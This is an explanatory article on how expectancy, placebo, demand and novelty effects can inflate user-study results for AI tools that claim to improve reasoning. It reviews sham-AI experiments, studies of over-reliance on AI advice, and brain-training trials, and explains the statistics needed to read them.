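# Controlling expectancy effects in tests of AI tools that claim to improve human reasoning

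## Why belief in a reasoning aid can look like better reasoning

A reasoning aid is an AI tool claimed to improve its user's reasoning or judgment, not only to get work done. Examples include an assistant that points out gaps in an argument and a chatbot that plays devil's advocate before a decision. Developers usually support the claim with a user study in which people who have the tool score higher on some test, or say they think more clearly, than people who don't. Some of that difference may be an expectancy effect, which is any change in an outcome caused by what a participant believes the tool will do. Such effects have long been known in medicine, where patients who expect a treatment to help often report feeling better even when the pill has no active ingredient. A study that compares a tool with no tool measures the tool's own effect and the expectancy effect together, and its result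 alone can't separate them.

### A running example and the statistics needed to read it

Take an argument-checking assistant. The user reads a short argument, and the assistant responds with questions ("What else would have to be true for this to follow?") in place of a verdict. The questions are its active ingredient, meaning the specific feature that is supposed to improve reasoning. A researcher recruits 200 people and gives them a 20-item test. Each item presents an argument and four possible flaws, one of which is the real one. Half the participants work with the assistant open and half have no tool. Suppose the first half average 13.2 correct answers and the others 12.0. (All figures for this assistant are illustrative.)

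The control group works without the tool, and its score estimates what the tool users would have scored without it. For that estimate to be fair, chance has to decide who gets the tool, a procedure called random assignment. If participants could choose, the more enthusiastic ones might pick the tool, and their enthusiasm could affect their scores. But random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, only at the moment of assignment. Once participants know whether they have the AI tool, the groups differ in their beliefs as well as their tools.

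A gap of 1.2 points means little to someone who doesn't know the test, so researchers usually divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the effect size, written d, is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. With bell-shaped scores, the average tool user would score higher than about 66% of the control group. Hedges' g is the same ratio with a correction for small samples, which make d slightly too large. At 100 people per group the two are nearly identical, while at 10 per group a d of 0.40 becomes a g of 0.38.

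The 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.0 points. With only 20 people per group, the same gap would have an interval from −0.7 to 3.1, which includes zero. Adding participants narrows the interval but doesn't remove expectancy effects, so researchers can measure an expectancy effect precisely in a large study and still attribute it to the tool.

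### Placebo, nocebo, demand and novelty effects

Suppose now that the assistant's questions are useless. The 1.2 points could still appear.

A placebo effect is an expectancy effect that improves the rated or measured outcome. A participant who thinks the assistant makes people sharper might read each argument twice and get more of them right. The harmful counterpart is the nocebo effect, which *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes for interfaces as a loss in both performance and ratings. It could affect a user who has heard that chatbots make people lazy. It is more misleading in the control group, where people who signed up to try an AI learn that they won't get one. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* (Locher, Gaab and Blease, 2018) points to the same problem in psychotherapy trials: patients on a waiting list often get worse, and researchers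 too readily credit the resulting gap to the therapy. If the assistant appears to add 1.2 points, but disappointment lowered the control group's score by 0.6, half of the apparent benefit comes from the control group doing worse.

A demand effect is a change in participants' answers or behaviour because they guess what the researchers hope to find and act on the guess. It can occur even when participants don't believe the tool works. A participant who finds the assistant pointless may still give it six out of seven for "helped me think" after working out that the researcher built it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this effect in 450 interviews in Bangalore for *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. Respondents were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it.

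The general size of demand effects is less settled. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 52 studies that deliberately manipulated cues about the hypothesis, and found an average shift towards the hypothesis of g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). On the 20-item test that would be about 0.6 points, if it carried over. The range to expect in any single study was much wider, from −0.46 to 0.89, so some participants apparently act against what they think the researcher wants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) tested 2,254 people on sharing money, judging a moral dilemma and attitudes to a group. Hearing the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but not how they responded. The setting may explain part of the difference, since anonymous online participants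 have no researcher in the room to please. Either way, subtracting a standard 0.21 from every result would be a mistake.

A novelty effect is a temporary change in effort, interest or ratings because the tool is new to the user. In the example, the assistant's questions are fun for the first half hour, which is as long as the test lasts. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of functionally identical mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots, labelling one of each pair "new" and the other "old". Up to 77% preferred the "new" version. Ratings of the "new" search engine rose by up to 7.1%, and participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse. The study isolated the effect of the label "new" on first use, but didn't measure how quickly that effect fades.

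These effects overlap in practice. A participant can work harder because the tool is new, because it seems powerful and because the researcher is watching, and researchers cannot tell from the score alone how much each reason contributed.

### How belief reaches the score

The simplest way that belief in a reasoning aid could improve performance is by making people try harder. Tronelli, Barbon and Mazza (2026), in *Supporting Visual Working Memory in Healthy Aging*, list motivation, goal setting and persistence among the ways expectations may affect performance, along with arousal and belief in one's own ability. Effort is hard to rule out even in studies designed to detect placebo effects. In *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals*, the researchers told the placebo group that the next task would be harder and the nocebo group that it would be easier, though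 everyone did the same task. They acknowledge that these instructions alone could have made one group concentrate more and the other less. *Cognitive Flexibility Training*, a trial in older adults, has a similar problem. Its information booklet mentioned that the researchers hoped to find benefits, and they suspect that participants put extra effort into the final tests as a result.

When people answer more items correctly because they tried harder, the gain is real, but it is a mistake to credit it to the assistant's questions. A note saying "please read each argument twice" might have helped as much. Belief doesn't always increase effort, either. *Cognition and the Placebo Effect* raises the possibility that people who expect a boost try less hard because they think the enhancer will do some of the work.

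Confidence can also raise scores without improving reasoning. A participant who feels supported guesses at items that a hesitant one would leave blank. With four options per item, guessing on four such items adds one point on average, which is most of the assistant's 1.2 points. Access to AI can easily raise confidence. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot rigged to give a confident wrong answer on about half the items. Average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it (g = 0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.77), and it did not fall reliably as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. This shows that confidence can fail to track accuracy, but it is not a clean measure of expectancy because the chatbot did supply answers.

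Belief can also change how people rate their performance without changing the performance itself. Winkler and Hermann (2019), in *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, gave 50 people the same inert nasal spray, with a little capsaicin so that they would feel something. Half believed it was the stimulant modafinil and half believed it was a drug that would dull them, while 25 others got no spray. On tests of attention and working memory, the groups changed by about the same amount. But the "modafinil" group rated the change in their performance much more favorably than the "dulling" group did (d = 1.16). That figure compares a group with positive expectations to one with negative expectations, so it overstates the effect of positive expectations relative to a neutral control. Other experiments that Winkler and Hermann review did find changes in test scores, so researchers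 can't assume that tests are free of expectancy effects.

### Why reliance matters most when the tool gives advice

If a tool proposes answers, belief has a much shorter path to the score: the user can simply accept them. Suppose a different version of the assistant names the flaw it sees in each argument. Let *a* be the share of items on which it is right, *u* the share the user gets right alone, and *r* the share on which the user takes its answer. If the user can't tell good advice from bad, then

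score = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

and each increase in *r* changes the score in proportion to *a* − *u*. Take a user who gets 60% right alone and an assistant that gets 75% right. Raising *r* from 40% to 80% lifts the expected result from 13.2 to 14.4 items out of 20. A glowing description of the tool might be enough to do that. With an assistant that is right only 45% of the time, the same increase in trust lowers the result from 10.8 to 9.6. The user's own reasoning is identical in all four cases.

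Real users can tell good advice from bad, but often only slightly. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed it on 92.7% of items when it was right and on 79.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy was 45.8% in the group without a chatbot, compared with 71.0% on items where the available chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow wrong answers, but this is only a correlation because the experiment did not assign levels of trust.

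*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing belief itself. Participants read transcripts of an old television game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. Only some were told how accurate the AI was. When the AI was right 20% of the time, uninformed participants became less accurate than they had been unaided, and disclosing the figure prevented the drop. When the AI was right 60% of the time, accuracy rose whether or not participants knew the figure. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the excess reliance on weak advisors to the gap between how well people expected AI to perform and how well it did.

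In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people correct their beliefs about an AI adviser's reliability only if someone tells them the right answers. With that feedback, participants followed a consistently correct adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the correct adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. A typical test of a reasoning aid gives no feedback until the end, so participants mostly keep the beliefs they arrived with.

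Even a measure meant to capture judgment can rise just because people rely on the AI more. "Appropriate reliance" is the share of cases in which a user follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), it rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as participants saw more detail about the advice of an AI that was right 75% of the time. But the conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, not in how well they told good advice from bad. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored 75%.

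An assistant that only asks questions can still suggest answers. If one of the four options on a test item is "the sample is too small", an assistant that asks "Is the sample large enough?" comes close to recommending that option. Users who trust the assistant will take such hints more often, and the points they gain this way are weak evidence of how well they would handle an argument alone.

### Why reasoning aids are especially exposed

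Drug trials deal with expectancy through blinding, which means keeping participants, staff or scorers from knowing who received which condition. Participants can be blinded because a sugar pill can look exactly like the drug. Locher and colleagues argue that talking therapies are hard to blind because patient and therapist both know what they are doing together. Reasoning aids have the same problem. Users can see whether an assistant is asking them questions, and when the comparison is with no tool, they know whether they have one.

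The claimed benefit is also partly a feeling. "It helps me think more clearly" is a natural promise and an easy questionnaire item. It is also a self-rating, the kind of measure on which Winkler and Hermann's inert spray had its effect.

AI's reputation can also raise expectations, so even a neutral description of an AI assistant may not leave participants with neutral expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use an ordinary computer mouse under different descriptions. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 with no claimed support to about 5.6 when the students believed AI was assisting the mouse. Kloft and colleagues found that people expected to do better with an AI even after reading that it would make them worse. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants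 trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. High expectations don't guarantee an effect, however. The students in von Felten and colleagues' study pointed no faster or more accurately with the "AI" mouse, and their ratings after using it were no better.

### Placebo studies and placebo-controlled studies

To separate the effect of belief from the effect of the tool, researchers need a sham control, a comparison tool that looks and feels like the real one but lacks the feature claimed to improve reasoning. For the argument checker, this might be an assistant with the same name and layout whose questions have no bearing on whether the argument holds. Locher and colleagues describe a placebo as an instrument for measuring a treatment, which researchers must tailor to that treatment, so a sham built for a computer mouse would not work for an argument checker.

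Researchers use shams in two kinds of experiment with confusingly similar names, a distinction that Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, brought into research on AI interfaces. A placebo study compares a sham with nothing, to measure what belief alone does. A placebo-controlled study compares a working tool with a sham, to measure what the tool adds to belief. Suppose the sham assistant's users average 12.7 items correct:

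| Comparison | Type of study | Gap in items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sham assistant (12.7) and no tool (12.0) | Placebo study | 0.7 |
| Real assistant (13.2) and sham assistant (12.7) | Placebo-controlled study | 0.5 |
| Real assistant (13.2) and no tool (12.0) | Ordinary user study | 1.2 |

Only the 0.5 is evidence about whether the questions work, and only if users of the sham expected as much from it as users of the real assistant did. A placebo study can't settle whether the questions work. Even if a fake AI raises scores, a real one may raise them further. Expectancy may also matter a great deal when people judge arguments, even if a fake AI has no effect in a pointing task.

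## What happens when people get a fake AI, or a false description of a real one

In a placebo study of AI, people use an assistant that does nothing but are led to believe that it works. Researchers first tried this with games and news feeds. In the experiments that Kosch and colleagues review, players found a game more immersive after hearing that it adapted to their performance, though it didn't, and users of a social media feed felt more in control when they had settings that changed nothing. Later results on feeds are less consistent. Von Felten and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Silas Hsu and colleagues that found no such effect. In these studies, researchers mostly asked people how the experience felt. Experiments on whether a fake AI changes how well people perform are newer, and most are small.

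### Expectations rise easily

Kosch and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people had 45 seconds to rearrange jumbled letters into an English word. In the first, they randomly assigned 369 people to hear one of three stories. One group heard that nothing would adjust the puzzles. Another heard that an algorithm would make them easier after errors and harder after successes. The last group heard that an AI would read their pulse and facial expressions through the webcam and pick puzzles to suit their stress level. Everyone actually got the same 20 puzzles in shuffled order. In the second experiment, 100 new people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. Half of the people started with the AI, and the other half started without it.

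The story about errors raised expectations above those of the group with no assistance. The webcam story did not reliably raise them in the first experiment (p = 0.086, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the story had no effect). It did in the second experiment, where each person could compare the two conditions. Participants expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. The researchers analysed only 255 people in the first experiment and 75 in the second, mainly because many participants failed questions about the story. The results therefore describe people who could answer those questions, and a less attentive group would probably have shown smaller effects.

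More elaborate props also raise expectations. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted 30 people with a cap of electrodes and told them that an AI was reading their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their visual processing. No sound played. The 27 people whose data the researchers analysed expected to score 480 points in a card game with the supposed boost and 347 without it. For their "AI" mouse, von Felten and colleagues staged a connection error, and in one condition they strapped a fake sensor to the participant's wrist. The two-point rise in expectations was about the same with or without the sensor.

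In all of these cases, people were told the AI would help. Kloft and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people perform worse. In their task, a letter flashed on the screen for a twentieth of a second, a scribble covered it, and the participant chose which of two letters it had been. Each of the 64 participants did 200 trials with an AI marked "active" and 200 with it marked "inactive". The AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, as measured by electrodes on their fingers, but the pace was random throughout. About half the participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance. The others read that it was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

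Both groups were optimistic about the AI. Combining estimates from before and after the task, participants put their score at about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, and the description made no reliable difference. However, the researchers tested most of the "negative" group first and most of the "positive" group afterwards, so differences between people who signed up early and late could have hidden an effect of the description.

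To test whether people had just not read the warning carefully, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 more people online. One group took a quiz about it without learning whether their answers were right, while the other had to answer every question correctly before going on. The first group still expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI. The second group expected only about 3 more, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Requiring correct answers also reduced optimism about overall performance and speed, but people still leaned towards expecting the AI to improve both (4.6 for overall performance on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral).

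Their written explanations suggest why the rest persisted. Of 90 comments about expected performance, 41 expressed trust in AI or treated it as inherently helpful. One person wrote that AI would help because it "will be programmed to do the task". Researchers who want neutral expectations therefore can't rely on a cautious paragraph in the instructions, because participants may not read it or may not apply it to themselves.

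### Ratings after use follow less reliably

A rating people give before using a tool is a prediction. For someone evaluating a reasoning aid, the bigger worry is that people still credit the tool after trying it.

In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated their performance with the fake AI higher than their performance without it, even after solving all the puzzles. In the first experiment, only the story about errors had this effect, and it was small. Ratings dropped after use in every group, including the one with no assistance, so part of what people learned was that the puzzles were hard. The gap that remained in the second experiment may include a demand effect, since every participant knew which puzzles the AI was supposed to have helped with.

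Villa and colleagues report that belief in the fake brain interface lasted too, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. After the game, agreement that the system had improved results averaged 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared this average with 3 as the neutral answer, but the midpoint of the scale is 4. The average is 0.44 points above that midpoint, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. Agreement that the system had "improved my cognitive abilities" averaged 3.93, which is almost neutral.

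Kloft and colleagues' participants rated the AI no more favorably. They put its effect on their performance close to neutral and slightly disagreed that it had improved their cognitive abilities, though they agreed that it had potential for the future. In these two experiments, belief alone did not lead people to say that the AI had improved their thinking, which is the claim that developers of reasoning aids most want users to endorse.

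With the "AI" mouse, perceived workload did not differ reliably between conditions. Usability scores out of 100 were 83.2 for the plain mouse, 82.7 for the "predictive AI" mouse and 73.3 for the version with the wrist sensor. The planned test found a significant difference (p = 0.02), but the data violated one of its assumptions, and a rank-based test without that assumption found no significant difference (p = 0.10). If the drop is real, it runs against a placebo effect, since the most elaborate story led to the worst ratings, perhaps because the sensor was a nuisance. In interviews, participants called the "predictive AI" mouse "smoother" and "faster". Open questions may reveal impressions that standard scales miss, or they may just prompt people to find something to say about the AI.

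### Measured performance barely moves

Belief had no detectable effect on the word puzzles. In the first experiment people solved 70.6% of them with no assistance, 71.1% with the story about errors and 67.6% with the webcam story. In the second they solved 61.2% with the fake AI and 60.8% without it.

In their second experiment, Kosch and colleagues found that people who expected more from the AI tended to do better with it. The difference between a person's expectations for the two conditions correlated with the difference in puzzles solved (r = 0.28, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers read this as partial support for a placebo effect on performance, but it could also come from practice. People who did the AI puzzles second had already solved 40 others, which could raise both their expectations and their scores. Because nobody assigned the expectations, we can't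 tell from the correlation which explanation is right. Von Felten and colleagues looked for a similar correlation with the mouse and did not find one.

Their pointing task is a standard test of input devices, in which people click back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances. It measures speed and accuracy together, in bits per second. The averages were 5.54 with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the two "AI" versions. Error rates were between 8% and 9% for all three, and none of the differences was significant.

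Kloft and colleagues' study is the exception. Participants responded in 604 milliseconds on average with the AI "active" and 611 with it "inactive", and they got 90.07% of letters right against 89.35%. The gain in accuracy was between one and two letters in 200, and participants had expected about 13. Practice affected speed more than the AI condition did. Participants were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first, over three times the 7-millisecond difference between the AI conditions. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions, so practice doesn't explain that difference.

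There is a more serious doubt about whether the 7 milliseconds reflect anything but chance. To compare the conditions person by person, one divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the individual differences, which gives a ratio called d_z. Here it was 0.12. With the 58 people in this analysis, an ordinary paired test would give

t = 0.12 × √58 ≈ 0.9

and significance requires about 2. Kloft and colleagues reached a firmer result by modelling some 22,500 individual responses. Their model allowed some people to be faster than others overall, but it assumed that the fake AI affected everyone equally. If people actually differ in how they respond to it, such a model understates the uncertainty.

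The belief check also gives a reason to doubt a placebo explanation. After the researchers revealed the deception, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed the story. Another 27 said they had been partly suspicious, and 10 said they had not believed it. The effect on response times did not vary with these answers, though a true expectancy effect should be larger in people who believed. The check may have missed a difference, because ten sceptics are too few for a sensitive comparison and some people may have claimed suspicion only because they had just learned the truth. Alternatively, something other than belief in the AI's help may have made people more alert. Participants in the "active" condition were told that the AI would "monitor your behavior", and people who think they are being watched may concentrate harder whether or not they expect the AI to help.

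### What the drift-diffusion model attributes the gain to

Faster responses can come from better processing or from hurrying, and higher accuracy can come from better processing or from taking more care. Kloft and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick two-way choices, to tell these apart. It breaks each response into steps:

1. The eye takes in the letter. This and the final key press take some time that has nothing to do with deciding, called non-decision time.
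2. Evidence then builds up unevenly towards one answer or the other, because the glimpse was brief and the signal is noisy. Its average speed towards the correct answer is the drift rate, *v*.
3. The person responds once the evidence reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The distance between them, *w*, represents caution. Wide boundaries need more evidence, so they make responses slower and mistakes rarer.

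If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size, the model gives

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*vw*))

average decision time = (*w* / 2*v*) × tanh(*vw* / 2)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With the average values that Kloft and colleagues estimated (*v* ≈ 1.97 and *w* ≈ 1.45), the formulas give 94.6% correct and a decision time of 327 milliseconds. A 10% increase in either *v* or *w* raises accuracy to 95.9%. But the extra caution adds about 43 milliseconds to each decision, while the faster drift saves about 21. Response times and errors together can therefore show which of the two changed.

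Under the "active" AI, the estimates imply a drift rate about 6% higher, boundaries about 2% further apart and a non-decision time about 4% shorter. On this account, participants extracted information from the glimpse a little faster and were readier to respond, but they weren't rushing, because they needed slightly more information before answering.

The model describes how the responses differed, but the cause is still unknown. Kloft and colleagues suggest that people may have felt more confident, since earlier work links confidence to drift rate. Closer attention could also explain the difference, and practice also raised the drift rate in their data. Like the simpler analysis, the model assumes that the sham affected everyone equally, so its estimates are open to the same doubt even though they look precise.

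### Risk-taking depended on how much people expected

A tool can also change how much risk people are willing to take, which Villa and colleagues measured with a card game. Players turned over cards one at a time. Most cards added 10 or 30 points, but one or three took away 250 or 750. Players could stop whenever they liked, so the number of cards they turned measured their risk-taking. The game showed the cards face up for a second and then shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow, which gave the fake brain interface something it could supposedly help with.

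On average, telling people that the interface was on had no clear effect. The estimated difference was about 0.8 more cards per round, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.0. However, the more points a person expected to gain from the interface, the more cards that person turned with it "on" compared with "off". The researchers did not assign expectations to the 27 participants, so those who expected a lot from a strange device may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they gambled.

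Aalto University's press release, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, is less careful. It states that most participants thought the technology had helped them and that "this made them take on greater risks". The experiment doesn't show that this belief caused the risk-taking. If the interaction is real, though, it matters for reasoning tests in which guessing earns points.

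### Real models under false descriptions

In the studies described so far, the AI did nothing, but most people who test a reasoning aid will have a working one, and what they hear about it may overrate or underrate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six real language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first saw a page describing a model from the same family. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger one (for example, reading about GPT-5 and then using GPT-3.5), and a third about a weaker one. Everyone then used the model for three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

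Before use, people who had read about a stronger model rated their model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. After three tasks, both groups' ratings had moved towards each other, but a gap remained. The quality of the finished work did not predict how much a person's impression of the model changed, but whether the model had met their expectations was a strong predictor. Part of that link comes from how it was measured, since someone who has just called the model disappointing will tend to rate it lower on the next questionnaire too.

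Each step up in the model's actual capability raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the description, from too weak to accurate to too strong, raised it by 0.14, which was not significant (p = 0.276). This result doesn't rule out an effect of the description, although Morabito and colleagues conclude that quality depended "only on the model's true capability". Their figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.39 per step in the description. Over the two steps from underselling to overselling, the difference could therefore be as large as 0.8 standard deviations, or slightly negative.

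The scores were also noisy, which makes a real difference harder to detect. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30. The human raters agreed with one another no better, which is unsurprising when the task is to judge whether a phrase is funny.

The description did seem to change how people worked. On the task with initials, people who thought they had a strong model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and waited less time between them than people who thought they had a weak one. The phrases they submitted were also closer to the model's wording, with an average similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.17 for the other group. This task always came last and was the most open-ended of the three, so either feature could explain why the difference appeared there.

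For a reasoning aid, how much of the thinking people did themselves may be the most important result in the experiment. Two people can hand in work of similar quality even though one did much more of the thinking. A test that scores only the finished work would miss this difference, and the person who mostly copied might do worse once the tool is gone.

Trust had less influence on results here than it does when people accept or reject an AI's advice. Morabito and colleagues suggest this is because the model writes most of the product whatever the user thinks of it. That explanation doesn't apply to an assistant that asks questions, because the user has to produce the answer.

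### What the results support

| Experiment | Expectations | Ratings after use | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment (255 analysed) | Higher with the story about errors, not reliably with the webcam story | Same pattern | No significant difference: 71.1% and 67.6% of puzzles solved, 70.6% with no assistance |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment (75 analysed) | 3.3 more puzzles in 40 | Higher with the fake AI | No significant difference: 61.2% and 60.8% |
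| Villa and colleagues (27 analysed) | 134 more points out of 930 | Close to neutral | Skill not measured; no clear average effect on risk-taking |
| Kloft and colleagues (64 analysed, 58 for performance) | About 13 more letters in 200, before and after use combined | Mostly close to neutral | 7 milliseconds faster, 0.7 percentage points more accurate |
| von Felten and colleagues (28 analysed) | About 2 points higher on a 7-point scale | No reliable difference | No significant difference in pointing |
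| Morabito and colleagues (162 analysed) | Intelligence rated 0.67 points higher out of 7 for oversold than for undersold models | Smaller gap, still present | 0.14 standard deviations per step in the description, not significant |

The results in the left-hand column are the most consistent, showing that people usually expect more when they are told that an AI is helping them or that their AI is a good one. Their ratings after use sometimes stay higher and sometimes return to neutral, so researchers can't take these ratings at face value or assume they are purely a placebo effect. Effects on performance were small or undetected, and the one positive result is not robust.

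The experiments are too imprecise to show that belief doesn't affect performance or that only questionnaires need a sham control. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may be equally compatible with an effect that matters. In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, the fake AI's advantage was 0.4 percentage points, but the 95% interval implied by their figures runs from about −5 to +6. On the 20-item argument test, 6 percentage points would be 1.2 items, which is the whole apparent benefit of the argument-checking assistant. An experiment this imprecise can't rule out that belief produced all of that benefit.

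Kosch and colleagues also calculated that their data were 7.7 times more likely if the fake AI had no effect than under a standard alternative. This is better evidence of no effect than a non-significant p-value. But that alternative allows for a wide range of effects, many of them large, so the figure is mainly evidence against large effects and much weaker evidence against small ones.

The mouse experiment has the same limitation. Von Felten and colleagues chose a sample of 28 to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, roughly half a standard deviation. If the true effect were as small as the 0.12 that Kloft and colleagues report for speed, a paired comparison of 28 people would detect it only about one time in ten, and an 80% chance would require around 550 people. Von Felten and colleagues acknowledge this for their performance measures, describing the results as consistent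 with no difference but not as proof of it.

To show that an expectancy effect is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand what range of effects would be too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval around their estimate to fall within that range. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people. For the word puzzles, that would mean analyzing data from 300 participants instead of 75, and the interval would still extend about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate.

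### Few of these tasks involve reasoning

Identifying a letter, clicking on a target and turning over cards have little in common with finding the flaw in an argument. The word puzzles come closest, but each has a fixed answer and a 45-second time limit, which leaves little room for the extra persistence that belief might produce. People are already practised at using a mouse, and they were right about 90% of the time in the letter task, so they had little to gain on either task. A motivated person can do more with a long argument, such as reread it or look for a counterexample. Belief could therefore matter more in reasoning than in these tasks, but it could matter less if the difficulty is knowing what to look for and effort doesn't help with that.

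The fake assistants also gave no advice, so such placebo studies cannot measure whether people's beliefs about a tool affect how much they rely on its answers.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing reasoning, but neither measures how belief alone affects its quality. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants faced moral dilemmas alongside what they believed was an autonomous AI. In fact, a hidden assistant was playing recorded answers, some with a short ethical justification. Participants gave their own answers after hearing these. Because the "AI" took a position each time, a change in people's choices could come from the answer or argument they heard as well as from their faith in AI. The dilemmas also have no agreed solutions, so the answers can't be scored for accuracy.

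The other experiment, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), uses a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants choose between taking only Box B and taking both boxes. They hear that an AI has already predicted their choice, and that Box B contains $3 if it predicted they would take only that box and nothing if it predicted they would take both. Their choice can no longer change the contents, which is a reason to take both. But people who think the AI can foresee what they will do may take only Box B, as if their choice still affected what is inside. The researchers treat that choice as a sign that belief in AI prediction changes how people reason about their options. The task can't show whether this change makes their reasoning better or worse, because different ways of reasoning recommend different choices.

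## What brain-training trials show about expecting to think better

Experiments on brain training are more relevant, because several of them use reasoning tests to measure the effects of belief. Brain-training programs are computer exercises, mostly of memory and attention, that companies sell as a way to become smarter. George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects* quotes the website of one company, NeuroNation: "the more you train, the smarter you can be." Scientists disagree about whether this is true, and in 2014 they published two opposing statements, each with hundreds of signatures (Masurovsky, 2020, *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*).

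Brain-training programs, like reasoning aids, are hard to blind. Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expectation effects in working memory training* that any active ingredient will make the training look and feel different from a version without it.

The outcome measures are similar too. Many trials use matrix puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind an abstract pattern and pick the missing piece. Psychologists treat these puzzles as a measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge. But people solve them after the training ends, so the trials are more like testing people without an AI assistant than with one.

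### The same training under two flyers

In 2016 Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues put up two flyers at George Mason University. One advertised a study of "brain training & cognitive enhancement", and the other mentioned only the credits students could earn. Twenty-five people signed up through each flyer. All of them took intelligence tests, spent an hour on the same memory exercise and took more tests the next day. In the exercise, called the dual n-back, people follow a stream of sounds and a stream of images at once, and respond when either repeats an item from n steps earlier. An hour of this is too short to make anyone more intelligent, so the researchers attributed any gain to belief.

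People who had answered the suggestive flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, according to the abstract that MindBlog (2016) reprinted. The others didn't improve. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the gain was 0.33 to 0.67 standard deviations. A gain of that size on the 20-item argument test would be one to two items, about as much as the argument-checking assistant appeared to add.

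However, the flyers may have affected who volunteered as well as what they expected. Jarrett (2016), in *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*, reports that the suggestive group believed more strongly that intelligence can change. The flyer may have created that belief, or it may have attracted people who already held it and were keener to do well. Both groups did equally well on the memory exercise, which Jarrett takes as a sign that they were equally motivated. But they could have tried equally hard on the exercise and not on the test that followed. The experiment therefore can't show whether belief raised the scores or the suggestive flyer attracted different volunteers.

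Foroughi and colleagues found that 17 of 19 earlier brain-training studies had recruited people with openly suggestive adverts, but their findings don't show that those trials were wrong. In a randomised trial, hopeful volunteers end up in both groups, so the advert biases the comparison only if the real training seems more like what was advertised than the control task does. Foroughi told George Mason University that the findings "do not invalidate previous work".

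Attempts to repeat the result have failed. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2021) describes an earlier study that used the same recruitment method and sample size, but with two groups that held similar beliefs about intelligence, and neither group improved. For the new experiment, the researchers recruited 50 students with a poster saying that memory training can improve fluid intelligence. Half believed that intelligence can change and half believed that it can't. After an hour of training, neither half had improved reliably on matrix puzzles. The memory exercises differed from Foroughi's, and with 25 people per group the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

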